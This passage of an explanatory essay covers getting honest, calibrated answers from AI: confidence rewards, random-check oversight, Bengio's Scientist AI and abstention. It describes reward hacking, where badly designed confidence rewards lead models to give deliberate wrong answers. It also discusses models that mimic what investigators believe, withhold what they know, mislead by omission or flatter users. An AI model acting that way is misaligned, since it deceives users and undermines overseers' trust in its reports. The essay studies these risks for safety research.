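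*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had found something similar a year earlier. Its combined forecasts from several trained models were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the leading reasoning models of the time, and good enough to make money on prediction markets. But both projects tested their forecasters on further forecasting questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes another model trained on tens of thousands of questions based on news stories. Researchers checked its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of questions but hadn't yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money.

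Some evidence that calibration spreads to new subjects comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Training on questions with checkable answers usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident mistake costs no more than a cautious guess. The paper has the model state its confidence as well, and adds a squared-error score for that confidence to the reward:

R = c − (q − c)².

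Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the model has a 60 percent chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average by saying 60 percent and 0.20 by claiming certainty. A model that states its true chance p of being right averages p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Ordinary training made calibration worse, but models trained this way were better calibrated on both the kinds of questions used in training and other kinds, with little or no loss of accuracy.

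Whether a model can gain by making deliberate mistakes depends on the exact reward. If the developer used the logarithmic score instead, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating zero confidence. With this reward, a deliberate mistake gives a higher average score on any question where the model's best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed confidence rewards led to reward hacking in practice, and that most of the lost accuracy was on harder questions.

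Measuring calibration requires known answers, so even the unfamiliar questions in these tests had them. The results suggest that calibration carries over from one checkable subject to another. This is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised cautious wording for arithmetic questions would probably have done badly on other subjects. But a model that gives the answers investigators would reach, even when they would be wrong, could pass all of these tests.

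In a more demanding test, researchers would train the model only on questions that people answer correctly, then ask it questions that most people get wrong but whose answers the researchers know. If the model repeated the common mistakes, it would probably have learned to report what people believe. Correct answers would be good evidence against the simplest kind of human simulator, but not against one that imitates experts.

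Developers could also look inside the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity contains information, missing from its stated confidence, about whether its answer is correct. But a detector that reads this activity also has to learn from questions with known answers, so it could learn to detect whether investigators would accept an answer rather than whether it is true.

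### Investigating a few answers thoroughly

A developer can make more questions resolve by paying for investigations. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggested asking an oracle only questions that people could solve given enough time, then thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. After the oracle has answered, the developer must randomly choose which answers to check, as in Christiano's counterfactual oversight. If a thousand checks find no mistakes, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 answers in 1,000 are wrong, no matter how many questions the oracle has answered.

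The possibility of a check can also affect the reward for answers that nobody checks. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies students who mark their own home exams. A teacher can call a few of them in for a supervised resit. Every student wants the highest possible grade, and the teacher wants honest reports with as few resits as possible.

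In their method, the chance of a check rises with the reported score. The teacher first picks a cutoff, and any student who reports a score at or below it gets the cutoff as a grade without a check. For a report r above the cutoff g, the chance of a check is

(r − g) ÷ (r + x),

where −x is the lowest grade the teacher may give a student caught lying. With a cutoff of 50 and a lowest grade of 0, it works out as follows.

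| Reported score | Chance of a check | Average grade if the report is true | Average grade if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 17% | 60 | 50 |
| 80 | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 50 |

Students who lie get 50 on average, however large the lie, and telling the truth always gets them at least that much on average. But the method overstates weak students' grades, because they get 50 too. Meir and colleagues prove that no other method that satisfies their rules can reduce both this overstatement and the number of checks. If grades were distributed like scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, the teacher could check 20 percent of students and overstate grades by less than 5 percent on average.

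This version assumes that a check reveals the student's ability exactly. Investigating an AI's answer gives only a yes or a no, so checking the AI's stated confidence that the answer would survive is more like testing a student whose score varies from day to day. Meir and colleagues' simplest method for such cases checks a report r, now between 0 and 1, with probability r. An unchecked report scores 0.25 + r. If the report is checked, the score is 1.25 if the answer survives and -0.75 if it fails. An AI with a 60 percent chance of being right averages 0.61 if it reports 0.6 and 0.45 if it reports 1. The developer has to run a great many investigations, since 60 percent of answers reported at 0.6 need one.

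The method fails for questions that nobody can investigate. An accountant might establish for 5,000 dollars whether a restaurant was losing money before its rent rose, so checking one such answer in a hundred at random would cost an average of 50 dollars per answer. But no amount of money can establish how an operation would have turned out for a patient who didn't have it. If the developer still gave a reward of 0.25 + r for unchecked answers about that operation, the AI would do best by always claiming certainty. Giving no reward removes that incentive, but the developer then has to rely on carry-over again.

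Random checks also give only limited support for trusting an AI on questions that never resolve. They work because the AI can't predict which answers someone will check. But it may well be able to recognize that nobody could check a claim about how an operation the patient never had would have gone. A thousand successful checks on accounts and calculations sample only checkable answers, so they give no statistical guarantee about answers that can't be checked.

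### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that practises judging whether claims are true even when nobody can check them. In the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI treats people's statements as observations and the truth of those statements as a hidden cause.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version. Before training, a program rewrites the data so that every record is true. For example, it records the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards as a claim the society made in 2025. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as plain facts. For each claim, the AI must consider "this claim is true" as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A user can then ask how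 probable the claim is, instead of what a person would say about it.

Suppose an AI starts out 50 percent confident that high rent closed a restaurant. If journalists blame the rent in 90 percent of cases where it was responsible and 60 percent of cases where it wasn't, they blame it 75 percent of the time overall. After reading one article that blames the rent, the AI should raise its confidence to 60 percent. It should still give a 75 percent probability that a journalist writing about a similar closure would blame the rent.

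The 90 and 60 percent figures are difficult to learn. If journalists blamed the rent 75 percent of the time whatever had happened, they would produce the same number of such articles, but an article would then be no evidence of the cause, and the probability should stay at 50 percent. The AI can't tell from the articles alone which account is right. It needs cases in which somebody established the cause, or an assumption about how the truth influences what people write. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually give the simplest explanation of what many different sources say. They present this as an unproven premise to test.

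The design also keeps the effects of the AI's answers out of its training. The AI learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and find the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. The chance is at most this share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

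They argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to playing Go at random. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, the chance of winning is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

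That comparison seems less convincing for the human simulator. Repeating what people would believe produces many coordinated errors, but it may be a simple rule that a model can easily learn. The bound is also limited to predictors that would cause serious harm. A predictor that repeated the popular explanation whenever a restaurant closed might harm nobody, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

Bengio doesn't claim to have solved the problem of the diamond. He said in the talk that the AI might withhold things it had worked out, but that with enough data and computing power, people could trust it when it was confident. Asked what might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the AI's hidden variables would drift. A statement labelled "the diamond is in the room" might then mean something else. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could hold information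 it can't express in words.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method falls short in theory and practice. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that rewrites the data must do but gives no complete algorithm for it. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Money is less of an obstacle since the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

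### Declining to answer

If an AI declines to answer questions that don't resolve, nobody has to assume that its accuracy on resolved questions carries over to them. Armstrong suggested limiting an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which also leaves it less room to persuade anyone. Bengio's version sorts statements into true, false and unknown according to their probability, and a separate safety check can withhold a prediction that might cause harm.

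Developers can use questions that resolve to train an AI to decline when it is unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "undetermined" earns 0, answering raises the AI's expected score only when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. A larger penalty makes it more cautious. But this training covers only questions that resolve, and the AI's estimates of its own accuracy may be less reliable on the rest.

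People who get no answer still have to decide. Suppose 100 people ask an AI whether to change careers. It would advise 70 of them well, but it declines to answer because 70 percent is below its threshold. If 55 of them would choose well on their own, declining means 15 more people choose badly. But if the AI would have advised only 40 of them well, 15 fewer people choose badly because it declined. Nobody can find out which case applies, because people who change careers never learn how the old one would have gone.

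Some people will ask another AI if the first one doesn't give them a verdict. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner and is told "undetermined" may therefore switch to a chatbot that developers trained on users' approval.

A less drastic option is to give only the checkable parts of an answer. The patient with back pain could learn how quickly people recover after surgery, how often complications occur and how the long-term results compare, and then decide whether faster relief is worth the risk. That would be most of what many patients need, but it would be much less useful to someone who wants to know why the pain began.

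Somebody still has to choose which facts to include, and an AI can mislead by omission even if every statement it makes would pass a check. Under this scheme, the AI gains nothing by making the selection either slanted or fair. A doctor could write a standard list of questions for the AI to answer in full, but the list, like a judge's scoring list, would cover only what its writer had thought of.
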